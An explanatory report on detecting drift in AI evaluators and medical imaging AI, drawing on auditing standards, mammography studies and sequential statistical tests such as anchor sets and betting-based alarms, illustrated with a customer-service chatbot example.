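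The FRC says that earlier test evidence probably remains valid after an update that lets the company receive a new report, but not after one that changes how data is calculated. This distinction is harder to draw in advance for an AI evaluator. Someone who rewords an instruction for clarity may change the evaluator's verdicts without meaning to, and would find out only by testing the new wording on graded answers.

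Auditors who rely on many controls must test some of them in every audit, rather than all of them in one year and none in the next two. This gives them evidence in each audit about the company's general standards. A company with a dozen AI evaluators could stagger its human checks for the same reason. If three evaluators on the same commercial model fail in one month, the company has grounds to recheck the other nine early.

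A three-year limit would be far too long for the chatbot. At a d of 0.8, a hidden change would go undetected for 27 months on average, while the evaluator graded 11.7 million answers. Auditors can accept the longer interval because they look for changes in every audit and do not depend on controls alone. ISA 330 requires them to test the figures directly for every material type of transaction, balance and disclosure, however low the risk appears. The company could do the equivalent by having people grade a few answers every week during the validity period and using those grades to estimate the pass rate.

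Both standards warn against treating the absence of known errors as evidence that a control works. If an auditor's direct tests find no errors in the accounts, that does not prove the control works, because there may have been no errors for it to catch. Similarly, a month without customer complaints does not show that the evaluator is catching bad answers.

### Whether an AI evaluator is unchanged software

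The case for reusing old tests assumes, as the FRC states, that an automated control should work consistently unless someone changes the program or the data it uses. That reasoning can fail for an AI evaluator, because the company may be unable to verify that the evaluator is unchanged, and even an unchanged evaluator may perform differently on new answers.

A company can verify that a model hasn't changed if it runs the model on its own computers. It compares the model file's current digital fingerprint with the one from the day of the check, much as an auditor compares compilation dates. With a commercial model, the company has to rely on the provider to say whether the model has changed. Under AS 2201, benchmarking is especially suitable for purchased software when program changes are unlikely, for instance because the vendor gives customers no access to the code. Customers of an AI provider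 usually can't change the model either, but the provider can change it overnight.

AS 2201's rules for outside service providers are a closer match. They apply when a company hands part of its accounting to another firm and the auditor has an independent report on that firm's controls. If significant time has passed since the tests in the report, the auditor must ask whether the company has noticed any changes, such as a notice from the provider, a new contract, data that looks different or errors in the work. Depending on the risk, the auditor may then contact the provider, visit it or commission further tests. Few users of an AI model could arrange such a visit, but the PCAOB also accepts evidence from the customer's side. For example, a company can redo a selection of the provider's work and compare the results, as people do with an AI evaluator's work in a human check.

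An AI evaluator can pass an answer on Monday and fail the same answer on Tuesday. If that randomness is stable, the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity still stay the same over thousands of answers, and the company can measure them with a sample of 300. But the company can't test just one answer of each kind, as an auditor might when checking a program that blocks unapproved invoices.

New answers are the bigger problem. The payment program checks the same condition on every invoice, so a few tests can support a conclusion about millions of invoices. An AI evaluator has no condition that anyone can read and verify, and its measured specificity is an average over the kinds of bad answers the sample happened to include.

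Suppose the evaluator catches 90% of bad answers about delivery but only 50% of those about billing. If a quarter of the bad answers concern billing, the evaluator's specificity is 0.80. A price rise then brings more billing questions, and soon half of the bad answers are about billing. Specificity is now 0.70, below the company's pass mark, although neither the model nor the prompt has changed.

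A fingerprint on the model file therefore justifies a longer validity period only as far as evaluator drift is concerned. The company still needs a limit based on how fast its customers' questions change, but it can justify a longer limit by measuring specificity separately for each major topic.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international auditing standards, has begun to question the premise. Its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) records requests for clearer guidance on how audit firms should manage technologies that are opaque, adapt over time or don't always produce the same result. *Strengthening Risk-Based Audit Framework* (2026), also from the IAASB, announces a consultation on a revised ISA 330, which opened in August 2026 with comments due by December 15.

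The Australian board's guide to the proposals, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026), includes a question on how emerging technologies may affect the consistency of automated controls. The draft would still let auditors use evidence from earlier periods. It would no longer require them to test the figures directly for every material item, and in some lower-risk cases tests of controls alone would be enough. An undetected change in an automated control would then be more serious, because the auditor would have less evidence from other sources that could reveal it. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final standard, which would apply to accounting periods starting about 18 months after its approval.

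## What medical AI shows about rechecking after a change

Breast screening has well-documented cases of AI tools that began making errors after something around them changed. In Britain, two specialists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and the screening service recalls women with suspicious images for more tests. An AI tool for this work scores each mammogram and flags the woman for recall if the score reaches a threshold. An AI evaluator that rates answers from 1 to 10 and passes those rated 7 or higher has the same design and can fail in the same way.

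### A new machine and a software upgrade

*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial AI tool on 55,916 past mammograms from a Scottish screening service. Nobody had evaluated the tool on the service's model of X-ray machine before. At the threshold its developer had supplied, 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, the tool would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

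The developer then used some of the mammograms to work out a threshold of 0.29 for the site, which revealed a second problem. During the study period, four of the five X-ray machines had received a routine software upgrade, though the AI tool itself had not changed. On the old software, the tool would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women, depending on the month. On the new software, it would have recalled between 23.8% and 38.6%.

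The machines received the upgrade at different times, and each machine's recall rate rose at its own upgrade, so a sudden change in the women attending can't explain the jump. The first human reader, looking at the same images, recalled between 3.8% and 6.9% of women each month before the upgrade and between 2.5% and 7.9% after it, with no loss of accuracy.

Separate thresholds for the old and new software, 0.27 and 0.43, reduced the tool's overall recall rate to 13.0%. That was still more than twice the first reader's 5.4%, though the tool would also have caught 277 of 303 cancers where the reader caught 261. (The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in its guidance *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, runs the two problems together, as if the upgrade had tripled recalls to nearly 50%. The figure of nearly 50% came from the developer's threshold,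 and the tripling showed up at the site's own.)

A list of triggers that covered only changes to the AI tool would have missed this upgrade. The customer-service company could have the same problem if its web team changed how the chatbot formats its answers. The AI evaluator's ratings might shift even if people graded the answers exactly as before.

### A threshold from 2016 in use in 2023

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI at two London screening services from November 2023. Its output did not affect any woman's care. The researchers had chosen a threshold for each service using data from 2016. After about two weeks, they compared the AI's recall rate with the first human reader's and then adjusted the thresholds.

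| | AI, old threshold | First reader, same period | AI, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The AI was meant to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. Service 1 only just met this target, partly because the human recall rate had risen by almost one point. At Service 2, the AI's recall rate was still more than five points above the first reader's after the adjustment.

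Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes. Human readers had become less likely to recall women since 2016, especially at service 2, and the mix of cases differed. The services had also introduced a newer model of X-ray machine, the same one as in the Scottish study. In the researchers' older data, the AI would have recalled 10.9% of women screened on that model and 6.3% of those screened on its predecessor.

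### Why the ranking held while the threshold failed

The AI's AUC (area under the curve), a common measure of performance, was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms, so by this measure the AI had not deteriorated. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the threshold is 0.30, four healthy women score 0.05, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.28, and a woman with cancer scores 0.60. Only she is above the threshold, so only she is recalled. A new machine then adds 0.10 to every score. She still ranks first, so the AUC is still 1, but two of the healthy women now score 0.32 and 0.38 and would be recalled too. If the threshold is raised to 0.40, only the woman with cancer is recalled.

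*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in treatment decisions. A model can keep ranking patients correctly while the number who qualify for treatment rises or falls. The paper distinguishes this from a change in how patients' data relate to their outcomes, which calls for recalibrating or updating the model. It gives the view of an expert group convened by the British medical devices regulator.

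A new threshold helps only to the extent that the tool still ranks cases well. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one AI tool to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. With a single threshold, it flagged 23.5% of the images from Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from Philips machines. It caught only 66% of the cancers on the Philips machines, where radiologists had caught 94%.

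Separate thresholds cut the share of flagged images across all machines from 18.6% to 12.7%, but on the Philips machines the tool still caught only 77% of cancers. Even that figure is probably an overestimate, because Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same mammograms they tested them on. They conclude that some machines may have to be used without the AI.

A company can copy the threshold repair only if its AI evaluator returns a rating. An evaluator that answers only "pass" or "fail" has no visible threshold to move, so a developer has to reword the prompt and hope the evaluator's strictness shifts by the right amount. With ratings, the company can choose a new threshold using one set of human-graded answers and check it on another.

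### Quick baselines and slow ones

Kelly and colleagues could act after two weeks because they compared the AI with human recall decisions. The AI result was typically ready 18 minutes after a woman's screening, and the first human reading about two days after. A full count of cancers takes much longer because some appear only between screenings or at the next one, three years later.

| Baseline | When it is available | What it can miss |
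|---|---|---|
| Human recall rate | Days | Whether the AI and the reader recall the same women |
| Disagreement on individual women | Days | Which of the two is right |
| Cancers confirmed after this screening | About three months | Cancers that the human readers missed |
| All cancers up to the next screening | 39 months | Whether the AI version now in use is equally good |

The recall rate is good for spotting a possible problem, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. An AI that recalled women at random could still match the human rate of 5%. Human readers also change over time, as they did in London, and clinicians who work with AI for years may lose some of their skill.

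Cancers are a better standard, but they are few. The London study found 73 among 9,266 women, or about nine a week, so one extra miss would lower that week's sensitivity by 11 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five points takes 150 to 200 cancers. At the London rate, two services together would need four to five months to collect that many. Measuring sensitivity separately for each ethnic group would take far longer.

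The results also depend on which cancers count as missed. In the researchers' older data, the AI caught 91% of the cancers that the service confirmed after the screening. When they also counted cancers found over the following 39 months, the AI caught 54% and the first human reader caught 44%. The shorter count favours the human readers, because a woman gets a biopsy only if they recall her. If only the AI flags her scan during a silent trial, she gets no further tests, and her case counts as a false alarm in the shorter count even if she has cancer.

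The company has similar choices. Within a day, it can compare the AI evaluator's pass rate with its support agents' pass rate and treat a widening gap as a reason to recheck. To find out which is right, it needs individual answers graded carefully, ideally with an adjudicator to settle disputes.

### Two versions on the same scans

A new version of an AI tool can be better on average and still make new mistakes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer version of one commercial tool on the same 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928. The table shows how many cancers received the highest risk score, 10.

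| | Old version | New version | Gained the top score | Lost it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 | 689 | 58 | 11 |
| 200 cancers found between screenings | 90 | 89 | 23 | 24 |

The new version moved 47 of the 200 cancers into or out of the top group, even though the second row shows almost no change. Both radiologists had rated three of the 11 cancers in the last column as suspicious, so some of the new version's mistakes were on cancers that people found fairly obvious. The new version also gave the top score to 31% of the women whom radiologists had recalled needlessly, up from 25%, so greater agreement with people can include greater agreement with their mistakes.

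A company can make the same comparison before it switches evaluators by running both versions on its fixed anchor set. If the verdicts are pass or fail, it needs human grades only for the answers on which the versions disagree, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong. Those grades show which version is more accurate on the set, but the company still needs a fresh random sample to learn whether that version is good enough.

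Test sets with extra cancers make comparisons between AI and human readers more precise, but they can distort the human baseline. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* compared two versions of an AI tool with trained readers through an external quality assurance scheme. Readers who know that a set contains many cancers may recall more women than they would at work, and an AI that recalls too many women would then look normal beside them.

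The Royal College of Radiologists gives a more drastic example, from software that counts and measures nodules, small growths in the lung, on CT scans. After an update, a hospital ran both versions on the same scans. The two versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up. The Royal College gives neither the number of scans nor a source, so these percentages may be very imprecise. They also don't show which version was right.

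Doctors often watch nodules for growth, so an update to the measuring software between two scans could make a stable nodule seem to grow or shrink. Measuring the earlier scan again with the new version avoids this. For the same reason, the company should have a new evaluator regrade some of last month's answers before anyone reads a trend from the chart.

### What the Royal College asks of hospitals

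The Royal College's guidance, from March 2026, asks each hospital to put a named person in charge of monitoring its AI tools and to keep an inventory of them with their software versions. British regulations already require such an inventory for software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The hospital should then audit, where possible:

- how often the AI's output is correct, ideally against laboratory results or the patient's final outcome, and otherwise against the radiologist's report or later scans
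- how often the AI and clinicians disagree, and how much it matters
- whether results differ between scanners or image-processing software
- whether the patients have changed, for instance in age or in how common the disease is
- whether the AI keeps missing the same kind of abnormality
- what happens afterwards, such as the number of follow-up scans

Staff should be especially watchful after any change to the AI, the scanners or the software around them.

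In one worked example, a hospital checks an AI's results for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. It first runs the AI in shadow mode, hiding the results from clinicians, and compares them with the clinicians' reports. It repeats this audit once the AI is in use. If the rate of disagreement rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, the hospital could review the affected cases and monitor all pneumothorax results more closely until it understands why.

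The Royal College lets each hospital set the frequency of audits, the sample size and the threshold for action, in proportion to the clinical risk and the workload. This is partly sensible, because a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain needs more scrutiny than one that sorts routine scans. But each audit needs enough cases to show that the difference between 3% and 8% is unlikely to be chance. With 100 cases in each audit, a difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time even if nothing had changed. With 300 cases, that falls to less than 1%. A small hospital could reach 300 by pooling its audits with those of others that use the same tool, and the Royal College keeps a registry that could help it find them.

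The suggested method also misses some errors. In its simpler form, staff review only the X-rays that the AI flagged, so they can't learn how many cases it missed. In the fuller form, experts review only the cases where the AI and the radiologist's report disagree and count the rest as correct, so they overlook mistakes that both made. Once the AI is in use, radiologists write their reports after seeing its output, so disagreement may fall simply because they defer to it.

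The guidance compares monitoring to the MOT, Britain's roadworthiness test for cars. An MOT certificate expires after a year, but the guidance sets no date after which a hospital must stop using an unaudited tool.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform that comes closer to a recency rule. An AI model on the platform can't show results to clinicians unless it has a label that gives, among other things, the date of its last revalidation. For this to be a recency rule, the platform would also have to block models that were last revalidated too long ago.

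### Local rechecks and changes planned in advance

*Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) proposes that hospitals repeat validation for as long as they use an AI tool. A hospital first tests the tool on data from its own past patients, and the manufacturer retrains it on local data where feasible. The hospital then repeats the validation on a schedule, after events such as a safety incident or a new clinical procedure, and whenever monitoring detects a shift. Scheduled checks can be frequent at first and become less so as the hospital learns how fast things change.

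The main example is a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its accuracy varied widely between hospitals. When Covid arrived, alerts per patient rose substantially across 24 hospitals, and at least one large academic hospital had to turn the tool off.

The plan works best where hospitals can collect confirmed diagnoses automatically, because having staff establish them by hand makes each round expensive. Hospitals also depend on the manufacturer for repairs, since they can stop using a tool but can't retrain it themselves. Three of the plan's four authors work for x-cardiac, a device maker, and would have an interest in that arrangement. De Vries and colleagues expect that many centres would lack the data or expertise even to choose a new threshold alone, and suggest a national framework.

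The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, accepts "predetermined change control plans". In such a plan, a manufacturer states which changes it expects to make to an AI model, how it will validate each one, and how it will reverse an update that makes the model worse. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

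| Approach | What starts a check | Who acts on a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Royal College guidance | A local schedule, or a change to the AI or the equipment around it | The hospital, together with the supplier |
| Recurring local validation | A schedule, an event or an alarm from monitoring | The hospital can stop the tool, and the manufacturer retrains it |
| FDA change control plan | A planned change to the AI model | The manufacturer, which can reverse the update |

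A change plan covers the updates a manufacturer intends to make. The Scottish upgrade came from the maker of the X-ray machines, so a plan limited to the AI tool's own updates would not have prompted a check. Local validation could have caught the change, but only if the hospital had repeated the validation soon after the upgrade. The two approaches complement each other, but users of commercial AI evaluators have no equivalent of a change plan unless their provider offers one.

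Few manufacturers appear to plan for monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after release. The underlying review covered 692 devices and counted those whose approval documents contained a prospective study for that purpose. Other manufacturers may monitor their tools without saying so in those documents.

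Reports of harm don't fill the gap. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. Much of the information was missing, and the rest was often inaccurate or vague.

How often hospitals should check is still unsettled. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025) summarises a research roundtable where participants discussed monthly audit reports for high-risk systems. Most agreed that the right kind of surveillance depends on the model and on how likely its data are to shift.

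Dolin and colleagues want formal statistical tests in place of occasional manual reviews. One test would check whether performance has fallen below a required minimum, and another whether it has fallen by more than a tolerable amount since the baseline. A single pass mark does not distinguish the two. Suppose the specificity of the company's evaluator drops from 0.90 to 0.78. It still meets the minimum of 0.75, but the decline of 0.12 would exceed a limit of 0.10 and alert the company to a problem. Both tests need correct labels from after the release, which Dolin and colleagues say are often late, expensive or unavailable.

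### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Later outcomes can also mislead, because people may act on a good prediction and prevent what it predicted. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to develop sepsis. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of the cases among them.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Doctors treat flagged patients early |
|---|---|---|
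| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of sepsis cases the model flagged | 75% | 60% |
| Share of alerts that seem correct | 60% | 30% |

The model made the same predictions both times. It looks much worse in the second column because its alerts helped 30 people. If the treatment had always worked, every alert would look false. A model retrained on these records would learn that patients like these are fairly safe and might stop flagging them.

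Rotalinti and colleagues describe the problem in sepsis prediction, where early treatment can change patients' condition, what doctors order and the relation between the two. The bias can also make a tool look better than it is. The commercial sepsis tool that Hellmeier and colleagues discuss seems to have used antimicrobial drug orders in its score. Doctors order these drugs when they already suspect an infection, so the tool could perform well by repeating their suspicions.

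Running a model silently before launch yields outcomes that its predictions haven't influenced, since nobody acts on them. This is less useful for a later version, because doctors are still treating patients flagged by the old version while the new one runs silently.

After launch, a hospital could withhold the alerts for a small random group of patients and compare outcomes there. That is hard to justify if the alerts save lives. Statisticians can instead estimate what would have happened without treatment from similar patients who went untreated. The estimate is reliable only if the records include the reasons doctors treated some patients and not others, and if enough similar patients went untreated.

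Another remedy is to judge the prediction against something that treatment can't change. A biopsy shows whether a woman had cancer when she was screened, whatever her doctors do next. For sepsis, clinicians could review each record up to the moment of the alert, without seeing the alert or what followed, and decide whether an alert was justified. This takes expert time, and their judgement may be wrong, but it avoids counting a justified alert as false when early treatment prevented sepsis.

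The customer-service company can run the random comparison easily and with little harm. If it phones customers who received answers that the AI evaluator failed, it can skip the call for a random 5% of the 20,000 answers that fail each week. That gives it 1,000 cases a week to study that no call has affected. Its regular human check doesn't need this precaution, because a phone call can't change the text of an answer that the chatbot has already sent.

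## Telling whether the AI evaluator or the evaluated system has changed

Suppose the managers' chart drops from 80% to 72.5%. If the AI evaluator still has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, the share of good answers has fallen from 80% to 70%. But the chart would show the same drop if the chatbot had not changed and the evaluator's sensitivity had fallen to about 0.86. Without knowing which changed, the company could spend weeks repairing a chatbot that works, or dismiss a real decline as an evaluator error.

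Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call a version of this problem evaluator-replacement ambiguity. Replacing the evaluator can change scores even when the graded responses stay the same. The new evaluator may be more accurate or have different biases, or the software may read its replies differently. This last problem affected one of their own experiments, in which pairs of AI evaluators debated their verdicts. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But the software had counted every unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and hadn't stored the replies, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

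### Old answers and new ones

A fixed anchor set of the chatbot's past answers isolates evaluator drift, because those answers stay the same when the chatbot is updated or customers ask new kinds of questions. If the evaluator's verdicts on them shift by more than their usual random variation, something in the evaluator has changed, whether the model, the prompt, the settings or the software that reads the model's replies.

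A fresh sample shows whether the evaluator still agrees with people on current answers, but a poor result could have several causes. The evaluator may have changed, the chatbot may be giving answers that the evaluator was never good at judging, or the support agents may be applying a new standard. The company needs both sets to narrow this down:

| Anchor set | Fresh sample | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
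| Steady | Good | The evaluator still works, so a fall on the chart reflects the chatbot or the questions it gets |
| Steady | Poor | The evaluator is probably the same, but it grades current answers badly or people now apply a different standard |
| Shifted | Poor | Evaluator drift is the likely cause, though other changes may have added to it |
| Shifted | Good | The evaluator has changed but is still good enough, and pass rates from before and after are not comparable |

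A company that used only anchors would miss the problem in the second row. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained nine AI evaluators on answers from older, weaker models to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem. All nine were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. The evaluators hadn't changed, so an anchor set of older answers would not have revealed the drop. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points. The evaluators were fairly small models, and a large general-purpose model may hold up better.

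The fourth row also has a real example, from Sunkavalli's audit of essay graders. On a 1,000-point scale, the second version of Amazon's Nova Lite gave marks 125 points higher than the first version's, and it agreed better with the human grades.

Even a small anchor set can be enough to detect a change in the evaluator. In Sunkavalli's audit, comparing two versions' scores on the same 20 essays had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of four version changes. The fifth and smallest change, of 19 points, took about 100 essays. Comparing the scores directly also worked better than watching for a drop in agreement with people, which detected even the largest change only 77% of the time with 20 essays.

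A shift in the anchors' grades does not show which part of the evaluator changed. If the company stores the model's raw replies, it can run old replies through the current software to test the software separately. It can also regrade the anchors with last month's prompt.

Without anchors, even a large change can be impossible to explain. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) measured how GPT-4o's verdicts shaped the habits of another AI system. The effect was strong in all eight runs in May and absent from all eight in June, under the same model name. Liu attributes the change to an unannounced update. But the requests went through a third-party service, and the effect returned later in June when Liu used a different service, so the cause may have been the service or the software. Scoring a set of anchors in both months would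 at least have shown whether GPT-4o's verdicts had changed.

### The label drift trap

Agreement with people can fall on a fresh sample even if the evaluator is exactly as good as before. Suppose the share of good answers falls from 80% to 50%, while sensitivity stays at 0.95 and specificity at 0.80:

- agreement before: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 92%
- agreement after: 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 87.5%

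The evaluator was always worse at judging bad answers, and the chatbot now gives more of them. A company that requires 90% agreement would stop using a sound evaluator just when the chatbot was failing half of its customers.

Label drift can also make a worse evaluator look better. If the chatbot improves until 95% of its answers are good, while the evaluator's specificity falls to 0.60, agreement rises to about 93%.

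The company's separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity guard against both mistakes. Label drift also doesn't affect agreement on the anchor set, because the set's mix of good and bad answers never changes.

The chart itself would understate the chatbot's decline to 50%, because the reported pass rate would fall only from 80% to 57.5%.

A real collapse that large would probably also bring new kinds of mistakes, which the evaluator might be worse at spotting. The company should therefore remeasure the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity after a large change instead of assuming they are unchanged.

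### Betting that the evaluator has changed

A company that regrades its anchors regularly has to decide how large a shift counts as a change. Li offers a method for this that also decides whether to blame the evaluator or the evaluated system. It runs beside a quality monitor, in which a strong AI model scores a sample of new answers and an alarm sounds if the scores fall too low. That model is the evaluator under suspicion. The method has five steps:

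1. Before monitoring starts, the company sets aside anchors with human ratings, and the evaluator scores them all. The average difference between its scores and the human ratings is the baseline gap.
2. At regular positions in the stream of new answers, such as every fifth, the current evaluator scores one anchor drawn at random.
3. The method places imaginary bets on whether the new gap will be above or below the baseline. For each criterion in the rubric, one account bets that the evaluator has become stricter and another that it has become more lenient. Each account starts with $1.
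4. If any account grows large enough, an anchor alarm sounds. With five criteria, the threshold is $100.
5. If the quality alarm sounds first, the company waits for a set number of further answers before it blames the chatbot. If an anchor alarm sounds in that time, it blames the evaluator instead.

Scores and human ratings run from 0 to 1. For each anchor, the method computes

g = (evaluator's score − human rating + 1) / 2

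which is 0.5 when the two agree. The account that bets on a stricter evaluator is then multiplied by

1 + stake × (baseline − g)

where the baseline is the average g from step 1. The method sets the stake from earlier results only, so it never bets on a score it has already seen.

Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and the evaluator starts to score every anchor 0.25 below its human rating. Then g is 0.375. At the largest stake the method allows here, 2, each anchor multiplies the account by 1 + 2 × 0.125 = 1.25, so the account passes $100 after 21 anchors. In Li's tests with an artificial shift of this size plus some random noise, the median delay on one dataset was 120 answers, or 24 anchors.

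If the evaluator has not changed, the bets are fair, so each account's expected value stays at $1 even though the account grows after some anchors and shrinks after others. By Ville's inequality, a player in a fair game who can't go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100. There are ten accounts, two for each of the five criteria, so the chance of any false anchor alarm is at most 10%. That limit covers the entire monitoring period, so the company can check the accounts after every anchor and act at any time.

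Because the human ratings never change, any shift in the average gap between them and the evaluator's scores equals the shift in the evaluator's average score, so the alarm could detect it without the ratings. The ratings are useful for showing whether the evaluator has moved towards people's grades or away from them.

The wait in step 5 is necessary because the quality monitor depends on the same evaluator. If the evaluator becomes stricter, the chatbot looks worse, and the quality alarm can go off before enough anchors have come up to show that the evaluator has changed.

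### What the method caught

Li tested the method on two sets of about 1,500 human-rated items, one of AI assistants' answers and one of summaries. Li used stored scores to assemble simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300, and ran each test 60 times.

One test imitated a model update by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. Whether the method noticed depended on the anchors:

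| Anchors | How often the evaluator scores one | Change caught, assistants' answers | Change caught, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20th position | 4 of 60 runs | 4 of 60 runs |
| 150 | Every 8th position | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | Every 5th position | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The method never identified the evaluated system as the cause in these runs. That was partly guaranteed, because the quality monitor detects only falling scores and a more lenient evaluator raises them.

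A stricter grading prompt was a harder test. It told the model to keep the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower of two scores when in doubt, which made the evaluated system look worse. On the assistants' answers, the method correctly blamed the evaluator in 91 of 120 runs when it waited for 50 items after a quality alarm, and in 110 of 120 when it waited for 300. On the summaries, where the new prompt lowered the scores further, the longer wait gave the correct result in all 120 runs. (Li's abstract gives this as 240 out of 240, but the detailed results cover 120 runs.)

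In half of those runs, the evaluated system had also become worse. Li still counts "evaluator" as the correct verdict, because nobody can trust the quality alarm until someone has dealt with the evaluator. A company that gets this verdict therefore doesn't yet know whether its chatbot has become worse too.

Too few anchors can produce a wrong answer instead of no answer. In runs on the assistants' answers, an artificial shift made only the evaluator stricter. With 50 anchors, one scored at every 20th position, and a wait of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs. The quality alarm sounded long before the anchor alarm. With 200 anchors and one scored at every fifth position, this error never occurred.

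The customer-service company could have the evaluator regrade 200 randomly drawn anchors every night, rather than one for every five answers (20,000 a week). This would add only 1.4% to the evaluator's workload. On the assistants' answers, the method typically needed about 100 anchor scores to detect the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so 200 would probably reveal a change of that size by morning.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

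Li compared the betting method with a z-test, which the paper calls the industry's default practice. The z-test checks whether the recent average gap differs from the baseline by more than chance would explain, and Li repeated it after every anchor. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams of assistants' answers and 67% of the streams of summaries, compared with about 3% of each for the betting method. When a change did come, the z-test raised its alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs on the assistants' answers.

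The usual z-test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and the risk accumulates with repeated testing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after 14 tests and 93% after a year of weekly tests.

Each of Li's streams could include up to 240 anchor scores, enough for more than 200 tests. Successive tests shared most of their data, and this dependence kept the false alarm rate from reaching 100%.

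A single planned test doesn't have this problem. When Sunkavalli ran one test to compare two sets of scores from the same version, it raised a false alarm 4–6% of the time, as intended. A company that prefers a simple test can decide on the number of tests in advance and divide the 5% false-alarm rate between them, which allows each of 52 weekly tests about 0.1%. But each test then overlooks small changes, whereas the betting accounts add up weak evidence from week to week.

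Li also tried Page–Hinkley, an older method that accumulates small deviations, after tuning its threshold on 60 streams that contained no change. Its false alarm rate was 8% on the assistants' answers and 3% on the summaries, but it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs on the answers and 40% on the summaries.

### Changes that an average hides

Li's method tracks the evaluator's average gap. This average can stay much the same while individual verdicts change a great deal, as they did between the two versions of the mammography tool tested in Norway.

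Zhang and Yang (2026) found something similar in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, where they had old and new versions of several models score machine-learning research proposals. Google's Gemma 4 was much stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones. These shifts largely cancelled out, so the average change was too small to distinguish from chance.

The new version of Mistral Small had a worse fault. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made its scores nearly useless. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and the number of defects it listed still helped separate sound proposals from flawed ones. Someone who looked only at the average score would have concluded that the new version was a little more lenient.

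Zhang and Yang therefore propose asking three questions in order: whether the new version still tells good items from bad, whether it ranks the items differently, and whether its average score has moved. If more than half of its scores are identical, it probably doesn't tell good items from bad. An evaluator's ranking can also vary when it scores the same items twice, so a difference in ranking between versions counts as a change only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of one version.

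For pass/fail grades, the company can count changed verdicts separately for anchors that people passed and anchors that people failed. It should also break the anchors down by topic. Li's method pools all the anchors, so if billing questions made up a tenth of them and the evaluator became stricter by 0.25 on those questions alone, the average would move by only 0.025.

### Anchors that no longer fit

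An anchor set can show that an evaluator has changed without accurately showing how much the change matters. Zhang and Yang used 48 anchors, half of them chosen as clearly sound or clearly flawed, and compared the results with those from a wider pool of proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the pool. For OpenAI's models, the anchors understated the change. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool, and the two models fell on different sides of the cut-off for 12.5% of the anchors and 33% of the pool.

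Anchors can also leak, either because a developer pastes some into the grading prompt as examples or because they end up in a later model's training data. The evaluator may then grade them better than it grades new answers. Zhang and Yang's proposals came from conference submissions, and the newer version of the Qwen model recognised 29% of them, compared with 12% for the older one. A support chat is less likely to be public, but the company repeatedly sends its anchors to the model's provider. The company should check that the contract forbids training on the anchors, and keep them out of any repair work.

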